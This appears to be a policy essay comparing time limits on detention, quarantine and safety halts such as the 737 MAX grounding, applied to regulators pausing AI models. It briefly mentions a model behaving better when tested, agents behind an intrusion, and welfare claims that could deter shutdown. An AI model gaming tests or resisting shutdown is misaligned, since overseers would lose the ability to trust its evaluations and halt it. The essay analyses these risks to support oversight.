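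The U.S. Supreme Court chose six months because it wanted a uniform figure for judges across the country, thought 90 days too short, and had reason to believe that Congress had once doubted whether detention beyond six months would be constitutional. The figure had little to do with how long a deportation takes, and the Court acknowledged that the presumption served practical convenience. In 2005 the Court extended the presumption to people whom the government had never admitted to the country, though O'Connor stressed in a concurring opinion that it was only a presumption and that longer detention remained possible.

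Justice Kennedy pointed out in dissent that protecting the public was another reason to detain people the government could not deport, and that a dangerous person is no less dangerous because no country will accept him. The majority answered that potentially endless detention requires something besides dangerousness, such as a mental illness that helps to cause the danger. It said expressly that it was not considering terrorism. Another statute already let the government hold terrorists whom no country would accept, as long as it reviewed the decision every six months.

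*Zadvydas* interpreted a statute, so its reach depends on how Congress words other statutes. In *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018), the Supreme Court reversed a lower court's order requiring hearings every six months for immigrants detained while their cases were pending. It held that the statutes did not provide for such hearings and that judges could not add them merely to avoid a constitutional question. It sent the constitutional question back to the lower court without answering it. Legislators therefore can't rely on judges to add a time limit if a law on AI orders lacks one.

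Australia's highest court, the High Court, allowed detention with no foreseeable end in 2004 but overruled that decision in November 2023. The first case, *Al-Kateb v Godwin*, concerned Ahmed Al-Kateb, a stateless Palestinian born in Kuwait. He asked to leave Australia, but no country would take him. The court held by four to three that the government could detain him until it could remove him, however long that took. The 2023 case concerned a stateless Rohingya man known as NZYQ. The court held that his detention became unconstitutional once there was no real prospect of removing him in the reasonably foreseeable future.

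NZYQ had served a sentence for a sexual offence against a child. After the ruling, the government released about 150 other people, some with serious convictions. Within weeks, Parliament allowed courts to order that the most dangerous of them be detained again, for up to three years at a time. The government could still seek to detain people to protect the public, but it had to show a judge that each person was dangerous.

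### Removing a cap after the event

In 1986 a German court convicted a man known as M. of attempted murder and robbery. It sentenced him to five years in prison, followed by preventive detention, which German law then limited to ten years. According to *Preventive detention* (2010), a report by the German public broadcaster DW, he completed the sentence in 1991 and stayed in custody because he was considered a danger to the public. In 1998 Germany abolished the ten-year limit, including for people already in detention, and M. was not released when his ten years ended in 2001.

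In *Case of M. v. Germany* (2009), M. challenged his detention beyond the former ten-year limit at the European Court of Human Rights and won. The court treated the extension as an additional penalty, and governments may not impose a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the offence. The German government argued that M. was still dangerous. According to DW's *Preventive detention* (2009), the court found that the offences the government feared were not "sufficiently concrete and specific" to justify holding him.

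Long detention continued in Germany after the ruling. In May 2011 the country's Constitutional Court set stricter conditions for anyone still held past the old limit, and regional courts applied them. The Strasbourg court also upheld later detentions that rested on psychiatric evidence. DW's *Sexual offender loses appeal* (2017) describes one such case, of a man who had strangled a jogger when he was 19. He had served his full ten-year sentence by 2008, and the judges unanimously upheld his continued detention. A government can therefore sometimes detain someone beyond a cap by establishing a different ground, such as a mental disorder that needs treatment, but it can't simply remove the cap.

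### England's indefinite sentences

England and Wales provide the largest recent test of whether regular review is enough to end preventive detention. From 2005, judges could impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP) on people convicted of certain violent or sexual offences. The judge set a minimum term as punishment, after which the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. Courts imposed 8,711 of these sentences, some with minimum terms of less than a year.

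Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but only for new cases. Ministry of Justice figures show how slowly the remaining population fell:

| | June 2022 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Never released | 1,492 | 1,132 |
| Released, then recalled to prison | 1,434 | 1,602 |
| Total in prison | 2,926 | 2,734 |

The number of people on IPP sentences who had never been released fell by 24% in two years, but the total in prison on these sentences fell by only 7% because officials were sending released people back. Release comes with conditions, and someone who breaks them can be returned to prison without committing a new crime. They must then persuade the Parole Board to release them again.

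Release rates were lowest at the start. *Unjust Deserts* (Jacobson and Hough, 2010), a study for the Prison Reform Trust, reported that about 2,500 people serving sentences of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) had passed their minimum terms and only 94 had been released. The Parole Board had to be satisfied that a prisoner was safe. It looked for evidence such as completed courses on anger, drugs or sexual offending, but prisons did not have enough places on them. Two of the applicants in *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012) had minimum terms of nine and twelve months, which ran out before they could take the courses the Board expected. The European Court of Human Rights found the applicants' detention arbitrary for the periods in which the prison system gave them no real opportunity to show that they had changed.

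More courses would not have solved the whole problem, because prison removes the situations in which people used to offend. A prisoner can't show that he would stay sober with pubs nearby or keep his temper with a partner. The House of Commons Justice Committee reported in 2022 that the IPP sentence also caused acute psychological harm, partly through hopelessness, and that this harm made it harder for some prisoners to progress toward release. The committee recommended that courts resentence everyone still serving an IPP. The government refused on the ground that this would release dangerous people.

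Parliament did set a time limit on the last stage, release under conditions. Since 2024, people on release have been eligible to have their conditions ended after three years instead of ten. If the Board declines, the conditions end automatically after two more years without a recall, even if the person cannot prove they are no longer dangerous.

### How much of this applies to an AI system

Most of these protections exist because bodily freedom is so important, and a company loses none when its model is switched off. It loses the use of property, and its users lose a service they can often replace. The law also protects property, and the majority in *Zadvydas* remarked that the US Constitution demands more protection even for property than officials alone were giving the detained immigrants. A company could therefore expect a fair procedure, but it would have a weak claim to all the safeguards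 Foucha had.

The reasoning in *Addington* may favour the regulator on the standard of proof. The Court raised the standard because the patient stood to lose much more than the state. If a model can disable a power grid, mistakenly releasing it could kill people, while mistakenly halting it would mostly cost money. That comparison holds only when the danger is that large, and it would be weak grounds for halting a model over a few minor software flaws.

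A mistaken halt is also easier to repair than a mistaken detention. Nobody could give Jackson back his three and a half years, but a model's stored weights survive a halt, and a government could compensate the developer for lost income. A time limit still matters to the company, because if rivals are only months behind, as Amodei believes, a model could lose most of its commercial value during a year in storage.

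The comparison is weaker still because detention works only if the danger is in one place, as a person is, and an order against one company does not reach downloaded weights or equally capable rival models. If those copies and rivals leave the danger much as it was, the order bears little relation to its purpose under the test in *Jackson*. A regulator could answer that blocking the easiest way to get a dangerous system still helps. That is sometimes true, but the regulator should have to show it.

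A model is easier to test than a prisoner because testers can run it thousands of times in isolation, including in situations far too dangerous to arrange for a person on parole. An order that forbids all operation would prevent this testing. The company would then be in the same position as the IPP prisoners who could not get onto a course, because it would have to prove that its repair works without being allowed to run the repaired system. Any order that sets a condition for being lifted should therefore permit the testing that the condition requires.

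The rules in *Jackson* and *Foucha* apply best to AI because they depend more on the reason for the restriction than on the value of liberty. A restriction the state imposes for a stated purpose should end when it no longer serves that purpose. Because its trigger is a past event, the AI Kill Switch Act as written would fail this test, much as Louisiana's law did in *Foucha*.

*Foucha* also suggests how to deal with a government that changes its reasons. Louisiana first detained Foucha on grounds of insanity, then tried to keep him because of his antisocial personality once he was no longer insane. The June directive raised a similar problem, since officials had concerns beyond the jailbreak that Anthropic was repairing. If an authority discovers a second danger during a halt, it should have to state and prove it as a new case. Otherwise, the company could be repairing one fault while the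 order continues because of another.

The rule against retroactive penalties has less force for AI safety orders, because it protects people from punishment and a safety order isn't a punishment. Companies still have an interest in knowing an order's maximum length when it begins. If a legislature could abolish that maximum while the order was in force, the maximum would be nearly useless for planning.

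### Could the system itself have interests?

Some researchers think that halting an AI system could eventually matter to the system as well as to its owner. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of being conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. By "agentic" they mean, roughly, able to pursue goals of their own. Either property might give a system interests that people ought to consider. They do not claim that any present system has either property, but they ask companies to start assessing the possibility.

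In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, so software would not become conscious just by becoming more capable. An AI system's own account of whether it is conscious can't settle the question, because developers train it on large amounts of human writing about feelings. In *Illusions of AI Consciousness* (2025), Bengio and Elmoznino warn that if people come to believe AI systems are conscious and grant them something like a right to survive, they may hesitate to switch off a dangerous one.

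A temporary halt is probably the easiest case for both sides. A stored model is not running, so it is hard to see how it could suffer during the pause, and the developer can restart it unchanged. People who think AI systems might have interests have much more reason to object to deleting the weights. They might also worry about a containment order, because testers could keep a system running for months and put it through thousands of simulated attacks.

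## How does quarantine law limit the length of confinement?

Public health officers also confine people who have done nothing wrong, because those people might pass on a disease. For many diseases, the officers know the date after which a person who still feels well is no longer a danger, whereas a parole board never has such a date. The law therefore hardly needs to limit the length of confinement for these diseases. If a disease has no such date, as with HIV, a court can keep renewing an order for years.

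### The incubation period as a clock

Isolation separates people from everyone else when they are infected or officials reasonably believe they are. Quarantine separates people who may have been exposed to a disease but show no symptoms. Both definitions come from *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Center for Law and the Public's Health, 2001), a template that public health lawyers drafted for American states after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

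Doctors can often check whether an isolated patient is still infectious. But quarantine is for people who are not yet known to be infected, so its length depends on the incubation period, the time between catching a disease and showing the first symptoms. *Mayhew V. Hickox*, Dexter's note in the Maine Law Review, puts the incubation period for Ebola at two to 21 days and says that infected people are not contagious until symptoms appear. Someone who is still well 21 days after their last contact with a patient can therefore leave quarantine.

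The 21 days run from that last contact, regardless of when officials step in. If they find someone on day 12, they can justify only nine more days of confinement.

### The US federal rules

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can order the quarantine or isolation of people travelling between states, under Part 70 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The order must explain why the CDC reasonably believes the person is infected. It need not state an end date, which is not among the required contents listed in CustomsMobile's *Requirements relating to the issuance of a Federal order* (2017).

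Officials have 72 hours after apprehending someone to serve a federal quarantine order. The CDC must reassess the order within another 72 hours, so a person may wait up to six days for the first review. The official who issued the order may not take part, so a colleague does the review. *Mandatory reassessment of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release* (eCFR, 2017) requires the reviewer to consider new information and decide whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

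If the order stays in force, the confined person can request a medical review. A reviewer chosen by the CDC examines the evidence and recommends whether to continue, change or rescind the order. The CDC then decides. After that, *Medical review of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release* (eCFR) lets the person ask for release only by showing "significant, new or changed facts or medical evidence". The CDC does not have to prove its case again by any set date, though the person can still go to court.

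The lack of an end date does little harm with Ebola, because the CDC would have no grounds to confine someone after three weeks. In *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017), the CDC also committed to seeking the least restrictive means necessary. But if a danger had no natural time limit, a person confined under these rules would have to wait for new facts, which might never emerge.

### Thirty days in the model act, 28 in England

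The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act relies on judges instead. In a declared emergency, officials can quarantine someone by written directive if waiting would seriously jeopardise their ability to stop the disease spreading. They must then petition a court within 10 days, and the court must hold a hearing within five days of the petition. The judge can authorise up to 30 days if officials show by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, that confinement is reasonably necessary. Officials can seek any number of renewals, each for up to 30 days and on the same standard. The Arizona Legislature's *Due process for isolation and quarantine during a state of emergency* sets the same five-day deadline for a hearing, standard of proof and 30-day maximum.

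In extraordinary circumstances the judge can postpone the hearing by up to 10 days. Together, the limits allow 25 days before a first hearing, which is longer than the full incubation period of Ebola. The draft partly makes up for this by letting confined people apply for release. The court must rule on an application within 48 hours and, if it grants the application, schedule a hearing within another 24 hours. Officials must also monitor everyone they confine and release them immediately once they pose no substantial risk.

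In England, a local authority normally needs an order from a justice of the peace, usually a volunteer magistrate, before it can confine anyone. Under Part 2A of the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984*, the justice can make an order only if the person may be infected, the disease could cause significant harm, the person might infect others, and the order is necessary to remove or reduce that risk. The mildest measures available include answering questions, attending advice sessions and reporting on one's health. Stronger ones include staying away from work or from particular people, and the strongest are quarantine and detention in hospital.

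*The Health Protection (Part 2A Orders) Regulations 2010* require the authority to give the justice a report on the person's symptoms, diagnosis, test results or contacts, an explanation of how the disease spreads, and an assessment of the risk. The authority must also assess the options for dealing with that risk, so the justice can consider milder ones from the start.

Every order must state how long it lasts. Section 45L of the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984* limits detention, isolation and quarantine to 28 days, and a justice can extend them by up to 28 days at a time. As in the American draft, nothing limits the number of extensions. The section doesn't set out a test for extending an order. But an order expires unless a justice extends it, so in practice the authority has to return and show that the order is still necessary.

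| Rules | Longest single order | Limit on renewals | Who must act, and what they must show, to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | None stated | Not applicable | The confined person, by showing new or changed facts |
| Model state act | 30 days | None | Officials, by a preponderance of the evidence |
| England, Part 2A | 28 days | None | The local authority in practice, by showing necessity |
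| Sweden, 1988 act | 3 months, then 6 months at a time | None | The county medical officer, by petitioning a court |

### A nurse without symptoms

In October 2014, Kaci Hickox, an American nurse, came home from treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. New Jersey quarantined her on arrival. She had no symptoms and twice tested negative, and the state let her travel to Fort Kent, Maine. Maine officials asked a court to keep her out of workplaces and public gatherings, and three feet away from other people, until the 21-day monitoring period ended. These restrictions were looser than full quarantine and would have let her jog in a park.

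Judge Charles LaVerdiere granted most of the state's request to restrict Hickox on 30 October and withdrew most of it the next day, after a hearing. The Maine Legislature's *Public health measures* requires the state to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, the higher standard that the US Supreme Court chose for psychiatric commitment. It also requires the least restrictive measures that protect the public. Courthouse News reported that the judge found the state had not met its burden of proof and stressed that Hickox was not infectious. She still had to accept daily monitoring, coordinate her travel with health officials and report any symptoms at once.

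The two sides then agreed to leave this order in place until the 21 days ran out at 11:59 p.m. on 10 November, and the judge cancelled the full hearing on 3 November, according to Bangor Daily News' *Kaci Hickox, state agree to make temporary order permanent* (2014). The time limit made it much easier to settle. Neither side had to concede anything about how dangerous Hickox was, because that would become clear a week later.

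Dexter thinks the judge was too lenient because Hickox was entering the period when symptoms were most likely, early Ebola is easy to mistake for flu, and her roommate in Africa had caught it without knowing how. He would lower the standard of proof for such orders, since the Supreme Court required the higher standard for indefinite confinement and Hickox faced less than two weeks in Maine. His argument about proof has some merit, but his argument about sudden symptoms is weaker because daily monitoring was meant to catch them. Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for confinement if the warning sign comes before the danger, as it does with Ebola.

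### The last-resort test

The best-known international test for such measures is in the Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in Sicily in 1984 to interpret the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights. A restriction on a right must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, such as public health. It must also meet a pressing public need, be proportionate to the aim, and be no more severe than the aim requires. The government must justify the restriction, and the people affected must be able to challenge any abuse of it.

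The Principles are not binding and set no maximum number of days. They limit duration indirectly, since a restriction stops being necessary once a milder one would work. A World Health Organization opinion in *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient* similarly allows compulsory isolation for drug-resistant tuberculosis only after voluntary measures have failed.

*Enhorn v. Sweden*, a 2005 European Court of Human Rights case, shows what can happen when a disease has no predictable end. In 1994 Eie Enhorn learned that he had HIV and had unknowingly infected a younger man. A medical officer told him to inform partners, use condoms, limit his drinking and keep his medical appointments. He missed five appointments in two months. In February 1995 a Swedish court ordered him into hospital isolation for up to three months.

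Other orders followed, each for six months, until December 2001. Enhorn kept running away, once for two years, so he spent only about a year and a half in hospital, although the orders covered nearly seven years. Swedish law had most of the protections that reformers usually ask for, including short terms, a judge at every renewal, a right of appeal and a duty to end isolation immediately when the grounds for it no longer existed.

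These protections did little because officials were waiting for Enhorn's attitude to change. At a hearing in 1999, he offered tests showing that his liver was healthy. The medical officer gave them little weight because doctors had done them in connection with his confinement, never after a period of drinking. The judges extended the order partly because they were not convinced that he wasn't misusing alcohol, which nearly put the burden of proof on him. An independent psychiatrist thought that any prediction about whether he would infect someone could only be a guess, and that his conduct while free was the best evidence.

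The European Court of Human Rights found no indication that Enhorn had infected anyone, or even had sex, during his years at large, and this counted in his favour. It held that isolation must be a last resort, used only after the authorities have considered milder measures and found them insufficient, and that isolation loses its legal basis once it is no longer a last resort. Sweden could not name any milder measure it had considered for him between 1995 and 2001. The judges unanimously found a violation and awarded him €12,000.

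They did not set a maximum period. A Swedish parliamentary committee had proposed in 1999 that any compulsory isolation end permanently after three months, but the government had introduced no bill by the time of the judgment. In a separate opinion, Judge Jean-Paul Costa pointed to a contradiction in Sweden's case. He asked why the authorities had made so little effort to find Enhorn if he was so dangerous, and why they had extended the order for another two and a half years if he had infected nobody.

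### Is a dangerous AI system like an infection?

The comparison with quarantine works fairly well for copying, since model weights can multiply much as an infection spreads from person to person. Stopping one copy achieves little if others are running elsewhere, so officials need to trace them. English law lets a justice of the peace order the owner of a contaminated object to disclose where it has been and where related objects are. A regulator would want the same power over model weights.

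Copies of a model are also easier to assess than infected people, who may fall ill at different times or not at all even when they carry the same virus. Copies of the same weights start out identical, so testing one reveals a good deal about the others. However, the software and permissions around each copy can make one agent far more dangerous than another.

England's list of graded measures also translates well to AI systems. Reporting on one's health resembles sending activity logs to a regulator, staying away from work resembles losing access to tools, and quarantine resembles an isolated test environment. Under the approach in *Enhorn*, a regulator renewing a pause order would have to explain which of these steps it had considered and why they would not be enough.

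Because a model is property, the quarantine rules for objects are also relevant. English justices can order a contaminated thing to be quarantined or destroyed. The 28-day maximum covers only orders against people, but an order against a thing must still state how long it lasts. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, would not require orders to state their duration.

Quarantine differs from the containment of an AI system because a disease has an incubation period. Suppose a nurse has a 1 in 10 chance of having caught Ebola, and that half of infected people fall ill within eight days (both figures are invented). If she is still well on day 8, her chance of being infected has fallen to about 1 in 19. If she is well after day 21, it is close to zero. Waiting is informative because the disease develops whether or not anyone is watching.

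Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an AI model has a fault that makes it attack other computers, but only when it has open access to the internet. A regulator keeps the model isolated for 21 days and sees no attacks. The model would behave the same way in isolation with or without the fault, so the chance of a fault is still 1 in 10, and it would be the same after 21 months. The regulator would learn even less if the model were switched off. There is no known period after which an AI system that has shown no problems can be considered safe.

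Monitoring is also a weaker substitute for confinement for AI agents. LaVerdiere could let Hickox go shopping because she would have felt ill before she could infect anyone, but an agent may give no warning before it does harm. In July, Hugging Face had no sign of the intrusion until it happened, and OpenAI needed days to trace it to its own agents.

### What could replace the clock

Relevant tests can do what the passing days do for Ebola. If testers recreate the conditions that bring out the fault, and a faulty model fails half the time, one clean run cuts the chance of a fault from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 19, just as eight healthy days did for the nurse. Ten clean runs cut it to about 1 in 9,000, provided that each run is independent and the model doesn't behave better when it is being tested. (That last assumption is a big one.)

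A regulator could therefore base the length of an order on the time needed for a named set of tests. If a laboratory needs 20 days, the order would last 20 days, and the regulator would have to justify any more. The period should start when the company gives the laboratory what it needs, so that a company could not escape an order by withholding its model. After that, delays by the regulator should not extend the order, just as a late quarantine order doesn't give officials extra days.

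Confinement could also end with a verified repair, which resembles curing a patient. This suits a danger with a known cause, such as the jailbreak in Fable 5, for which Anthropic trained a new classifier. It works much less well for a general tendency to break rules, because it may not be clear what to repair.

Sometimes it would be easier to protect everyone else. If a model is dangerous because it can exploit particular flaws in widely used software, the order could last until the software's makers have released fixes and the most important users have installed them. Engineers can estimate how long that takes, and the fixes also protect against copies of the model that the order doesn't reach. But a capable model may find new flaws as fast as people fix the old ones, which would keep delaying the end of the order.

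Any of these endpoints is better than requiring the company to show that its model has become trustworthy. That requirement would repeat Sweden's mistake of waiting for a change of attitude that no agreed test could detect. A regulator may have good reason to act before it can name a test or a repair. In that case, the purpose of the first order should be to find one, and the regulator should have to show what it has learned when it applies to renew the order.

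## How do safety regulators decide when a halted activity may resume?

Regulators who ground an aircraft or stop a drug trial usually allow a restart once the company shows that it has fixed a specific problem. Unlike quarantines, these halts have no incubation period to wait out, though some laws give the regulator a deadline. Halts on an entire industry or field of research have ended on vaguer terms, because no single fix could satisfy the officials who imposed them.

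### Two crashes and a milder measure that failed

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX keep flying, but on 7 November it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that tilts the nose up or down, moved when it shouldn't. The FAA's final review (2020) describes this as an interim step while the agency and Boeing learned more. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157.

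Courts that review detention and quarantine prefer the least restrictive measure that will work. That preference is risky when officials don't yet understand the danger, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The November 2018 procedure relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond in time, but flight data from both crashes showed that the crews could not do so.

Dozens of countries grounded the MAX before the United States did, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), while the FAA kept saying the plane was safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite tracking and wreckage from the second crash suggested that the two accidents might have the same cause.

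### The grounding order of 13 March 2019

The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect at once. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. The order had no end date or scheduled review and would remain in force until the head of the FAA decided it was "no longer necessary to address an emergency". Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to petition a federal appeals court.

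The FAA's grounding order resembles an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, which would also have no end date and give the company 60 days to go to court. But the FAA tied its order to a continuing need, whereas the bill ties an order to a past incident. The statute behind the grounding also required the FAA to start a proceeding on the emergency immediately and, where practicable, give it priority over other work.

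The FAA's grounding order also allowed work on a repair. The agency could permit flights without passengers for testing, maintenance or storage, and could issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could try out design changes. English prisoners on indefinite sentences often had no comparable way to produce the evidence the Parole Board wanted.

### Seven faults and their repairs

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737 generation, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, this made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the wings met the air at a steep angle.

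MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor. If the sensor gave a false high reading, the software pushed the nose down. A pilot could correct this with a switch, but the software pushed again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Each push moved the stabiliser by the same amount regardless of its current position, so several pushes could leave the nose too far down for the pilots to raise it with the column alone.

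The FAA listed seven safety issues, each with a repair:

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares two sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate again and again | One activation for each steep-angle event |
| Repeated pushes could overwhelm the pilots | A limit that leaves enough control through the column |
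| Crews could not recognise and manage the failure | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display | The warning works on every MAX |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | A monitor compares the flight computers and shuts down erroneous commands |
| Nobody noticed that a repair shop had miscalibrated Lion Air's replacement sensor | An independent check after repair, and a test of both sensors before each aircraft returns |

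The computer fault was discovered during the review and had not been involved in either crash. Boeing also found that some wires in the stabiliser system ran too close together, and had to separate them. The FAA therefore kept the fleet grounded partly because of problems it had not known about in March 2019.

*Foucha* suggests that a second danger should normally need a new case. Even so, the FAA's decision to keep the MAX grounded over the new faults seems fair, because they affected the same stabiliser. An unrelated fault, such as one in the seat belts, would have been harder to defend as a reason. The agency also published its proposed requirements in August 2020 and took public comments on them.

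### Who verified the repair

More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full time, and the agency counted over 60,000 hours of work. About 50 of those hours were its own flight and simulator tests. It also analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing, so even a very thorough regulator depended mostly on the company's evidence.

The FAA itself made every decision about whether the redesigned 737 MAX complied with its rules. When it first certified the plane, it had delegated much of that work to Boeing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, a House committee later concluded that this had left the FAA with too little oversight, and found a "culture of concealment" at Boeing.

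The FAA also set up a panel of specialists from NASA, the Air Force, a government transport laboratory and the FAA's own staff, none of whom had worked on the original approval. Their report, FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), found the redesign safe once Boeing and the FAA had completed 11 tasks. The panel listed eight more that could wait, and four of these were still open when the MAX returned. One was to find a longer-term way of ranking a cockpit alert so that pilots would know what to deal with first. The panel explained that these tasks went beyond MCAS and that most also applied to the older 737s, which had flown more than 190 million hours without it. Letting some tasks wait was a sensible way to keep the review from growing indefinitely, since almost any inspection of a complex machine will find something to improve.

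Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union joined the FAA in evaluating the pilot training, and each decided for itself whether to let the MAX fly again. Other governments had already shown that they would act without the FAA, so the FAA also had to persuade them that the plane could return to service.

### The return on 18 November 2020

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the last steps before the grounding order was lifted. The FAA and Boeing flew the certification tests in the week of 29 June 2020. Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, took the new pilot training and flew the aircraft for two hours on 30 September. Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October, the FAA approved the design on 17 November, and Dickson rescinded the order the next day.

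The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 Max to fly again after 616 days, the longest grounding of any jetliner in US history, according to Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*. The Ethiopian crash investigation had not finished, but the FAA had an explanation that fitted both accidents and a repair for each known fault, so it did not think it needed to wait for the final report.

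The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the ban immediately only for newly certified aircraft. For the existing US fleet, the ban ended when the FAA published a directive that instead barred each aircraft from flying until its owner had repaired it. Pilots also had to complete the new training, and FAA staff inspected in person each aircraft built during the grounding.

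A fixed one-year maximum would have been dangerous here because it would have expired in March 2020, when the FAA knew what was wrong but had not finished testing the repair.

### The 787 returned without a known cause

The FAA had grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, six years earlier, and that time it let the plane return to service without knowing why the fault had occurred. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston with no passengers or crew on board. Nine days later, an overheating battery forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The Japan Transport Safety Board recorded four minor injuries during the evacuation.

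The FAA announced that US operators would have to demonstrate that the 787's batteries were safe before flying it again (International Airport Review, *FAA statement*, 2013). Its directive required "modification of the battery system, or other actions", using a method approved by an FAA manager, but no such method existed yet. A commentator in the trade publication AIN agreed that grounding the 787 was prudent, but called the wording "government gobbledygook" because it ordered a repair that nobody had designed. The complaint is fair, because an airline could not tell from the directive what it had to do.

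By March, Boeing had a plan that did not depend on finding the cause. According to the FAA (2013), it consisted of three layers of protection:

- better insulation and charging controls, to make it less likely that any cell in the battery would fail
- barriers between the cells, to keep one failure from spreading
- a sealed steel box around the battery, with a titanium duct to carry heat and gas out of the aircraft

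The FAA approved the plan on 12 March and ordered the changes on 26 April, about 100 days after the grounding began. It estimated the cost at roughly $465,000 for each of the six US aircraft. Ethiopian Airlines flew the first passengers on 27 April.

Another battery cell failure tested the design in January 2014, when a maintenance technician at Narita airport saw white smoke coming from a parked 787. FlightGlobal reports that Japan's aviation regulator found that two of the three layers had worked and that the aircraft had never been at risk, but the regulator still asked Boeing to redesign the battery. Japanese accident investigators closed their inquiry into the Takamatsu incident that September without finding a definitive cause, according to AIN (2014). The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, attributed the Boston fire to a short circuit inside a cell and faulted Boeing for not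 designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit.

A regulator can therefore accept proof that a failure will do little harm, even if it could still happen. This got the 787 back into service more than 500 days faster than the MAX. The approach worked for the 787 because the damage started in a box that engineers could seal. They could not have put a similar barrier between the MAX's software and its stabiliser without changing the software.

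### Sixty days to go to court

The FAA had no deadline in either case, but section 303 of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, sets one for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA can sue to stop pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency can issue its own order, which takes effect immediately but lasts no more than 60 days unless the agency sues within that time. If it sues, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

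The EPA used this power in May 2021 against the Limetree Bay refinery on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. The refinery had restarted in February and sprayed droplets of oil over nearby homes, where many people drink rainwater collected from their roofs. The EPA ordered it to stop on 14 May, and the Justice Department sued on 12 July, just before the 60 days ran out. By then the owners had closed the refinery indefinitely for lack of money. The case therefore shows that the deadline prompted the government to sue, but not what a judge would have required for a restart.

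Under the grounding order and the AI Kill Switch Act, the affected company has 60 days to sue, whereas under section 303 the government has that long to sue. This difference matters to small companies, which may not be able to afford a case against the government, and to customers, who may not learn in time that they have a reason to bring one.

Congress had to experiment to find a workable time limit for EPA orders under section 303. Until 1990 they lasted only 24 hours unless the agency sued. Lawyers can't easily prepare a case about a complicated chemical plant in a day, and a case about an AI model would hardly be easier.

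### Thirty days to answer

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with a clinical hold, for example if the trial exposes volunteers to an unreasonable risk. It can impose the hold by telephone, but it must explain the reasons in writing within 30 days. The company then has to correct the problems the FDA identified. Once the company submits a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it won't.

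If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial still cannot restart until the agency tells the company to go ahead. A new trial, by contrast, may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency has objected. This difference is reasonable, because the FDA has already found a specific problem in a trial on hold, while most new applications have none.

The 30-day duty mainly ensures that companies get an answer. It doesn't limit how long a hold can last, since the FDA can reject one response after another, or treat a response as incomplete, in which case the 30 days never start. But a company always knows which deficiencies it has to address, whereas Anthropic did not in June 2026.

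In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its trials of a COVID-19 vaccine after a British volunteer developed an unexplained neurological illness. British regulators let the UK trial resume within a week. The FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October, by which time it had reviewed safety data from the trials in other countries. Doctors could not establish for certain what had caused the illness. The FDA would have learned much less from the extra weeks if the trials in other countries had also stayed on hold.

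### The deepwater drilling moratorium

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month moratorium on new deepwater drilling, which stopped work at 33 exploratory wells. Nobody had shown that any of the 33 had the same fault, and investigators could not examine the failed safety valve because it was still on the seabed.

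Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued with other businesses. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June. He found that Salazar's department had not explained why one blowout made every deepwater rig an immediate danger, or why it had set the threshold for "deepwater" at 500 feet. The department had also implied in its safety report that independent engineers supported the moratorium, when they had reviewed only other recommendations.

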